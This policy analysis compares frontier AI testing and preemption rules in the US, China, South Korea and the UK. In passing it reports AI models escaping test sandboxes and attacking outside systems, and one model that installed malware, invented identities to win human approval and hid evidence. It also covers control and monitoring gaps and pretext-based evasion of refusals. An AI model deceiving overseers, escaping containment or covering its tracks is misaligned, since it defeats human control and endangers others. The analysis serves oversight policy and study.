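On balance, the critics are right about June and July 2026. OpenAI waited for government approval before its broad launch, and Anthropic could not restore its models until the government lifted its controls. It is less certain that this has become a standing system, because most of the evidence about what happened with Astra and later models is secret. No company is known to have openly refused a request, so nobody has tested how voluntary the framework is.

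### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, adding a set of promises from the companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment, and to prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. They also agreed to set up an internal team to check that these controls work, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An external auditor and a committee of each company's board provide further checks.

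On 3 December officials and the companies set the first deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
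| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The White House said the internal controls should "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models don't access digital systems in unexpected ways. Such access caused the July incidents, and this is the closest the federal government has come to asking for an alignment test. But each company writes its own standards, monitoring a model in use is not the same as evaluating it before release, and none of the milestones sets a result that would stop a release.

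The Accord has no legal force because it rests on no statute and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls it nonbinding. If a company misses the December deadline, the government can criticize it publicly but can't fine it under the Accord.

State law could make some of these promises enforceable. In California, a large developer that wrote its Accord commitments into its published safety framework could face a penalty for breaking them. A company could avoid that risk by leaving the commitments out of its framework.

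## Congress and the states: the dispute over preemption

Congress could preempt the state laws, meaning override them with federal law. A federal ceiling would stop states from going further than Congress does, while a floor would set a national minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. A ceiling could block the most demanding American testing proposals, which now come from California. Congress has enacted neither, but in November 2026 one of the two lawmakers who wrote the leading bill proposed changing it from a ceiling to a floor.

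### From the moratorium to a bill

The first serious attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill on 1 July 2025. The opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. President Trump still wanted a single federal standard, and on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

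Two months later the White House intervened in Utah against HB 286, a frontier AI bill written by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable". HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

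Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC says the new version, which relies on notices, drops "many important safety and testing requirements". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a proposed policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

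Meanwhile, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was trying to get preemption through Congress. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On 4 June they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would have left state rules on the use of AI in place.

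*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, described the draft as a way to turn the leading state transparency and audit laws into national standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that the draft turned a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the freeze. Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft and introduced its rules for frontier models on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

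### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers and what it requires

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out three tiers of developer. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
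| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department; summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

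The spending test covers companies that the state laws largely miss. A laboratory that earns $30 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI would count as large after three years, although its revenue is far below the states' $500 million threshold. The Commerce official in charge of the scheme could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the bill would not cover small, dangerous models even if developers learned to train them with much less compute.

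The bill has stricter rules for reporting incidents than the three state laws. Those laws require developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while the bill has no such condition. The bill doesn't define the term, but a developer would struggle to argue that it excludes agents that break out of a test and attack another company. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

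The yearly audit closely follows the Illinois one but gives the auditor somewhat better access, to systems and staff as well as documents. The audit still checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. The licensed verifier of a very large developer has the more useful job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

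That standard is difficult to apply because a verifier would have to weigh, for instance, faster medical research against a small chance of mass deaths, and the bill gives no method for doing so. Applicants for a licence propose their own benchmarks and metrics, so two licensed verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose which verifier to use.

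### Whether the bill requires a test before release

The FRONTIER Act does not require any specific test before a model is released. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses the results to decide on deployment. Because the developer must comply with its framework, it effectively has to do some kind of assessment. But it chooses the test and sets the limit itself, and the verifier's six-monthly reports are not tied to releases.

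The word "capability" also gives the bill the same gap as Executive Order 14110. The bill counts a model's evasion of control as a catastrophic risk, but a developer could test only whether its model can evade control, not whether it is inclined to. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could narrow this gap by specifying alignment evaluations in the minimum requirements for frameworks, which would be due within 180 days of enactment. Any real testing mandate under the bill would probably come from those regulations.

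Except in emergencies, the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release dangerous models, which Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. The Secretary would have to give reasons for each order and specify what would get it lifted, information Anthropic lacked in June.

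Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of the June directive, since officials could cite another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

### What section 9(b) would stop states from doing

Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate those who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

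The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office identifies state frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the target of preemption. The word "new" makes this less certain than the summary suggests, because a state could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new.

California's November proposal for compulsory independent testing falls within the second area. The bill would also expressly block state rules that require developers to obtain approval before release. But a state law seems to fall outside all three areas if it requires developers to run a specified test themselves and withhold any model that fails, without requiring them to disclose the result or hire an outsider. SB 1047's ban on release was roughly this kind of rule. Section 9(b) could therefore block a duty to publish a risk assessment but allow a ban on release, which the sponsors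 surely did not intend. Developers would presumably argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole.

The clause also protects more companies than the bill regulates. In section 9, "artificial intelligence developer" means anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, with no minimum compute or spending. A company whose model took less than 10^26 operations would have no federal duties under the bill, and states could not impose their own in these areas.

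Unlike the June draft, the July text has no end date for preemption. It also does not tie preemption to the federal duties meant to replace state law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the bill, warns that preemption could remain in force even if a court struck down the transparency duties, and argues that adding one sentence would fix this.

### Illinois's audit under a ceiling and under a floor

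On 19 November Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. She has not released the full text. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

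If Congress enacted the July text with its ceiling, most large developers would eventually face much the same yearly audit as Illinois had planned, but some would face none. If the act passed into law on 1 July 2027, Illinois would lose the power to enforce its audit duty that day, six months before the duty was due to start. Large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to hire an auditor under the federal act. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spends $250 million a year on AI development counts as large in Illinois, but its three-year spending of $750 million is too low for the federal tier. It would face no federal audit, and Illinois could not enforce its own.

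The interruption would be worse for rules already in force. California could no longer make developers follow their published safety frameworks, and the federal duty to have one would start a year later. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. Keeping them until then would remove the delay, though the company in the example would still escape.

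If Congress enacts a floor and leaves the audit provisions as they were in July, the Illinois law would be more protective for that company, because the federal act would not require it to be audited. For a company like OpenAI, the federal audit looks stricter, given the auditor's wider access and the daily penalties. Illinois could therefore lose its audit for everyone if the two laws' audit duties are compared as a whole, but would keep it where federal law requires less if they are compared company by company.

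The July text doesn't specify who would make this comparison, because a ceiling doesn't require one. Broadband Breakfast lists the question among those still open after the November summary. If the final bill leaves this open, courts will decide. A developer would refuse the audit, Illinois would seek a penalty, and a judge would have to decide which law protects people better. Judges in different states could disagree for years.

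Congress could give the decision to the Under Secretary instead, which would be quicker and more uniform. But the Secretary of Commerce appoints that official, so an administration opposed to state AI laws could find few of them "more protective". A safer rule would let each state law stand until a court finds it weaker. Developers would then face uncertainty about which state laws would survive, and could reasonably object that they had been promised a national standard.

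### The case for one rulebook

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues for uniform rules on grounds of cost. Its president, Matt Schruers, said on 1 December that companies need a standard they can follow in all 50 states, and that conflicting rules could drive smaller businesses out of some states. He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

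CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it is of little use for judging the savings from a bill that would displace only a handful of laws on frontier AI.

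Inconsistency among those laws is probably a small burden for now. The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording, and their heavier duties fall only on large companies. The argument for preemption becomes much stronger if states start to prescribe tests. OpenAI's and AISI's tests ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders, so if California adopted one and New York the other, the same model could pass in one state and fail in the other. A federal floor would not prevent this, because both states could claim that their requirements were more protective than those set by Congress.

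### Executive power and state experiments

EPIC's main argument concerns who has the power to preempt state laws. Its president, Alan Butler, wrote in December 2025 that the U.S. president has no authority to "eliminate" them, and EPIC told the FTC that the agency lacks that authority too. An executive order can direct the Justice Department to sue a state, but a court must then find that the state's law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. There is little federal law on frontier testing for a state law to conflict with, since the review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

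This objection to the 2025 order and the FTC's statement is convincing, but it doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act, because Congress can preempt state law by statute. Butler accepts that Congress should lead, but says it should match the strongest protections that states have adopted. He may underrate what an administration can achieve without legal authority. Utah's bill died after a letter, and Colorado weakened its law before any judge had ruled, although federal pressure may not have been the only reason in either state.

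Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, defends states as "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for his argument. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the June draft's frontier provisions borrowed heavily from California, New York and Illinois, and the July bill's compliance audit reproduces much of Illinois's. Congress would have had much less state law to draw on if the 2025 moratorium had passed.

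But developers usually release the same model nationwide, so an experiment in one state affects users in all of them. Fiefia partly concedes this, since he would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The FRONTIER Act and much of his own bill address those risks. He also objects that the June draft would preempt state laws for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, which would preempt them indefinitely.

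### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House does not appear to have voted on it by early December. The elections then changed the bill's prospects, because Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and will take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

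Obernolte still hopes to pass the summer's AI legislation before that date, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (24 November 2026). The Russian newspaper says the legislation includes $100 million a year for CAISI. That funding is not in the FRONTIER Act, so he may mean a wider package. He had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and Lau and colleagues say she may go ahead without him.

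A federal ceiling on state rules will be harder to pass in the new House, but Trump could veto a federal floor. He has called for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes, and a floor would let states keep theirs. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued in June that preemption would take a compromise between the parties, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The election strengthens that argument. The New York law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets.

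## China and South Korea: a content test and a compute threshold

China requires companies to test a generative AI service before they offer it to the public, and officials then test it too. The national standard for the companies' tests sets fixed sample sizes and pass marks, which the European and American rules lack. But the tests mainly check whether a model produces content that the state prohibits. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, addresses the risks of very large models but lets developers choose the tests.

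### The filing procedure

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. Coverage therefore depends on whether the public can use a model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. For example, the rules cover a small model behind a public chatbot but not a far more powerful one that its developer uses only internally.

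Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reports that this generally means all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products for businesses. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers with direct experience of the process in 2024. The procedure was changing often at the time and may differ between provinces, but it runs roughly as follows:

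1. The company registers its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. This step is largely a formality.
2. The company assesses its own model and training data, using the national standard described below.
3. It files the results with the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data. It also sets up test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch.
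4. Officials, or outside agencies working for them, test the model. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts it and they test it again.
5. The regulator accepts the filing and publishes it. The company can then launch the service and has to display its filing number.
6. After an important update, the company repeats its own assessment.

Companies still had to make both filings in 2026, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues in the lawyers' guide *Cybersecurity 2026*. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs just a local registration (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*).

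A company cannot formally fail any step in this process. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company that doesn't pass changes its model and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many companies gave up. If a company breaks the Measures, regulators can warn it and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The CAC can also have other agencies block access to services from abroad.

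Observers disagree about whether this counts as preclearance. The written rules make it look like registration, because Article 17 relies on 2022 rules that let companies file up to ten working days *after* a service starts. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who say that many firms now merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, says that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. The test accounts and repeated rounds support Sheehan's account. China seems to have preclearance for public chatbots in practice, though the written rules give it less support than one might expect.

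### The numbers in the national standard

The standard for the company's own assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it isn't legally binding in itself. It grew out of TC260-003, a 2024 technical document written by the committee TC260. CSET has translated the standard, published as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

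The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information services.

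| What the company checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | n/a | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
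| Training data, checked by software | n/a | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company decides how to distribute the remaining 870. It must update all three banks at least once a month.

The test in the third row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses anything sensitive. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health, and the model has to answer nearly all of them. The standard also defines model-generated content as raw, unprocessed output, so the 90% mark applies to the model's answers before any filter removes bad ones.

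The required scores may be higher in practice. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, cites NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, as saying that provincial offices often demand more than the minimums. NetEase advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. It gave this advice when the standard was still a draft, but the final version kept the same minimums.

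### One pass or fail decision

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest samples allowed. People find prohibited content in 62 of 1,000 answers, and software finds it in 87 of another 1,000. The pass rates are 93.8% and 91.3%, both above the required 90%. The chatbot refuses 287 of the 300 questions it should refuse (95.7%), which is also enough. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6%), which exceeds the limit of 15 (5%).

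The company has to meet every expected result, so those three extra refusals make the model non-compliant. It retrains the chatbot to be less cautious and tests again. The chatbot now refuses only 12 harmless questions, but it also refuses only 283 (94.3%) of the questions it should refuse, so it fails on that measure. The company has to keep adjusting until the model meets both limits.

A chatbot that refuses 5% of harmless questions in the long run would, by chance, refuse more than 15 in a sample of 300 about 43% of the time. The standard doesn't limit how often the company can draw a new sample, so a borderline model should eventually pass.

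The pass mark also applies to the combined score across all 31 risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 20 on privacy, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model that violates someone's privacy in all ten answers loses only one percentage point. It could fail every question on ten risks of this size and still reach 90%, provided it made no other mistakes.

### Behaviour outside the test

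All these checks assess single answers to single questions. None measures whether a model deceives its user, stays within its authorised scope or can carry out a cyberattack. An AI agent that took a password from a folder it had no permission to open would pass if it wrote nothing prohibited. Bit Wise points out that the question banks don't involve red-teaming, so a model could refuse a direct question and still answer it when the user claims to be doing academic research.

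The standard's nearest equivalent to an alignment requirement is a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It sets no pass mark for this, and an assessor only reviews the company's technical plans and records.

TC260-003 told developers to pay attention to severe risks from models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons, though it gave no details. The draft national standard dropped that passage. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, noted that the final version also concentrated on current harms.

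### China's rules on severe risks

China addresses these risks mainly through non-binding documents. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It sorts risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on a system's use, intelligence and scale, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In one of its scenarios, an AI system suddenly becomes much more intelligent, then acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports. The framework is not a regulation, but it could indicate which technical standards, and possibly laws, will come next, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

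TC260 has already replaced it with the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, which has a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. Its preface says that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. The CAC guided the drafting, so this is close to an official view, but the framework is still guidance.

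The government took some firmer steps in 2026. In a May policy, the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to a Reuters story carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. So far, neither step requires a test before release. The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new binding duties for developers, according to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China. The 2026 binding rules on human-like AI deal with companion apps and children.

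China requires companies to test their models for prohibited speech, but tests for severe risks are voluntary. In February 2026 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies can register to have their models tested and receive a certificate.

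It is unclear how much weight Chinese leaders give the second problem. President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's forum of China specialists, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, says the remark was his first known mention of AI loss of control but probably did not refer to alignment as researchers use the word. A state-affiliated think tank has ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. On 1 September, however, a senior CAC official warned specifically about models that break out of test environments and attack real systems, as happened in July.

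Developers fill some of the gap themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a published framework and tests for strategic deception, but *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doesn't count the lab among the frontier companies. The post puts the chance that DeepSeek secretly runs state-of-the-art tests for dangerous capabilities at less than one in five. This is one writer's guess, and it is hard to improve on because any such tests would be secret.

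Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, has acted more openly. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The decision seems to have been the company's own, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it can't control how people modify the model once the weights are public.

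### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties on systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold. The government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

A company whose system is above the threshold has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act doesn't specify a test, require an outside evaluator or let the ministry approve models before release. Of the seven questions that any testing mandate has to answer, the act settles which models are covered and leaves most of the rest to the developer or later guidance.

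South Korea's implementing rules cover a model above the compute threshold only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of broad and serious harm to life, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, the ministry reportedly knew of no model anywhere that met all these conditions. A model such as GPT-6 Astra might meet them now, but companies rarely publish their training compute. The act's other duties, such as labelling AI-generated content and taking extra care with "high-impact" uses like medical care and hiring, affect far more businesses.

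South Korea's maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000). A company that violates the safety duties can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the violation. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none is expected before late January 2027. Illinois can fine a large developer $1 million for a first violation, roughly 50 times as much.

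A start-up that builds a public chatbot on a small model would therefore go through the full filing process in China but have no Article 32 duties in South Korea. A developer that trains a huge model only for its own staff is outside the Chinese rules, but South Korea's threshold could in principle cover that model because it is based on the compute used in training.

### Whether China shows that preclearance can work

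China's record is evidence against the common objection that no government could test models fast enough to keep preclearance from holding up the whole industry. Regulators accepted 446 national filings in 2025, more than one a day, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 796 by the end of February 2026. Chinese developers kept releasing competitive models throughout, and Z.ai's latest is nearly as good at hacking as American ones. Bit Wise suggests that a licensing system built for content could also become a powerful tool against frontier risks.

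Those who doubt the comparison reply that the system works because what it tests is easy to score. A reviewer can compare an answer with a list of 31 risks and decide in a minute or so, so one person might review a thousand answers in a few days. An alignment test needs a realistic environment and a record of every step, which makes each run far more expensive. Its result can also change with the wording of the instructions, as AISI's result for Astra did, while a slogan inciting separatism is prohibited however the user asks for it.

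The tolerable failure rate also differs. China can accept a raw model that gives a bad answer one time in ten because filters will catch many of these answers and most of the rest do limited damage. Nobody would accept an agent that attacks outside companies that often. By the 3/n rule, showing that attacks are much rarer can take tens of thousands of runs without an attack.

Even the content scores may be less reliable than they look. Companies write their own questions, and the standard suggests that they use the question bank to improve the model and then retest it, so a high score may partly reflect preparation for the test. Companies can also hire outside testers, but almost none do, according to industry insiders cited by Bit Wise. This is presumably why officials run their own tests, which are secret.

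The doubters seem right about measurement. China hasn't tried to set a pass mark for alignment, so it hasn't shown that a regulator can set a sound one. But the administrative part of its system would be useful for any test, because officials get access before launch and companies can read the basic standard in advance, which Anthropic could not do in June. Officials can still ask for more than the standard requires, and the Measures give companies no clear way to contest this.

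Preclearance of services also misses two of the ways a model can cause harm. The first is through published weights, which anyone can run outside China or modify to remove the safeguards. Publishing weights isn't obviously a "service" under the Interim Measures. The second is through internal use and testing, which are exempt. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at AISI. Testing it for the 31 content risks would not have predicted this.

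The mandatory standard for agents will better show whether the Chinese approach can extend to alignment, because its drafters will have to decide how to score what an agent does. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260 has already proposed separate standards for testing agents. If the drafters follow GB/T 45654, they will specify a number of runs and a maximum failure rate, which no other government has yet done for a frontier model's behaviour.

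## The UK and the network of AI institutes: voluntary tests across borders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests frontier models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Unlike China's regulators, it cannot keep a public chatbot off the market until it is satisfied with it. AISI coordinates an international network of similar institutes, whose joint exercises offer unusually direct evidence on whether testers in different countries get the same result for the same model.

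### How AISI tests without legal powers

AISI has voluntary agreements with major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for early access to their models. In August 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

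No statute sets how long AISI has to test a model. Outside evaluators generally get anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days before release. With more time, they can write tests for the particular model and repeat any that went wrong, but the developer has to assign staff to help them and may have to delay the launch.

The government first gave the institute a broad remit, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to its 2023 press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. It shifted the focus to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.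 AISI still evaluates models for alignment, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, AISI's researchers remove many of the restrictions in public versions of a model and give it difficult tasks, such as finding software flaws. They then share their findings with the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards before release. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* claims this co-operation has helped to fix vulnerabilities before AI systems were widely used. The claim is plausible but hard to check, because the government doesn't link it to a particular model or fix.

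According to the trade association techUK (2024), the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and it limits what it publishes about proprietary or security-sensitive findings. It doesn't certify models as safe.

AISI's published findings have become more worrying. When the government announced AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, it said no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests. By August 2026 AISI had described a test in which Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence, all without specific instructions to do so. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, Eastern Eye reports.

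If a developer ignores a finding, AISI can publish it or warn ministers, but the developer still decides whether to release the model, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### The loss of access in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although similar American bodies had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

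On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

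A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI tested Astra before its release on 3 September, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account unless US officials had already finished with the model.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he credited weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, some held at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely, so the size of the gap in access is uncertain. When reporters asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed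 about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI can always test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In 2026 AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer withheld a model, AISI could therefore get a rough idea of its hacking abilities from open-weight models about half a year late, but it would learn very little about the withheld model's alignment.

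### The UK's position on legislation

Britain has no dedicated AI law. Existing regulators, such as the media regulator Ofcom, oversee AI in their own fields. In August Narayan told Reuters that ministers would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, but the government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that by October the government was preparing to call for international regulation.

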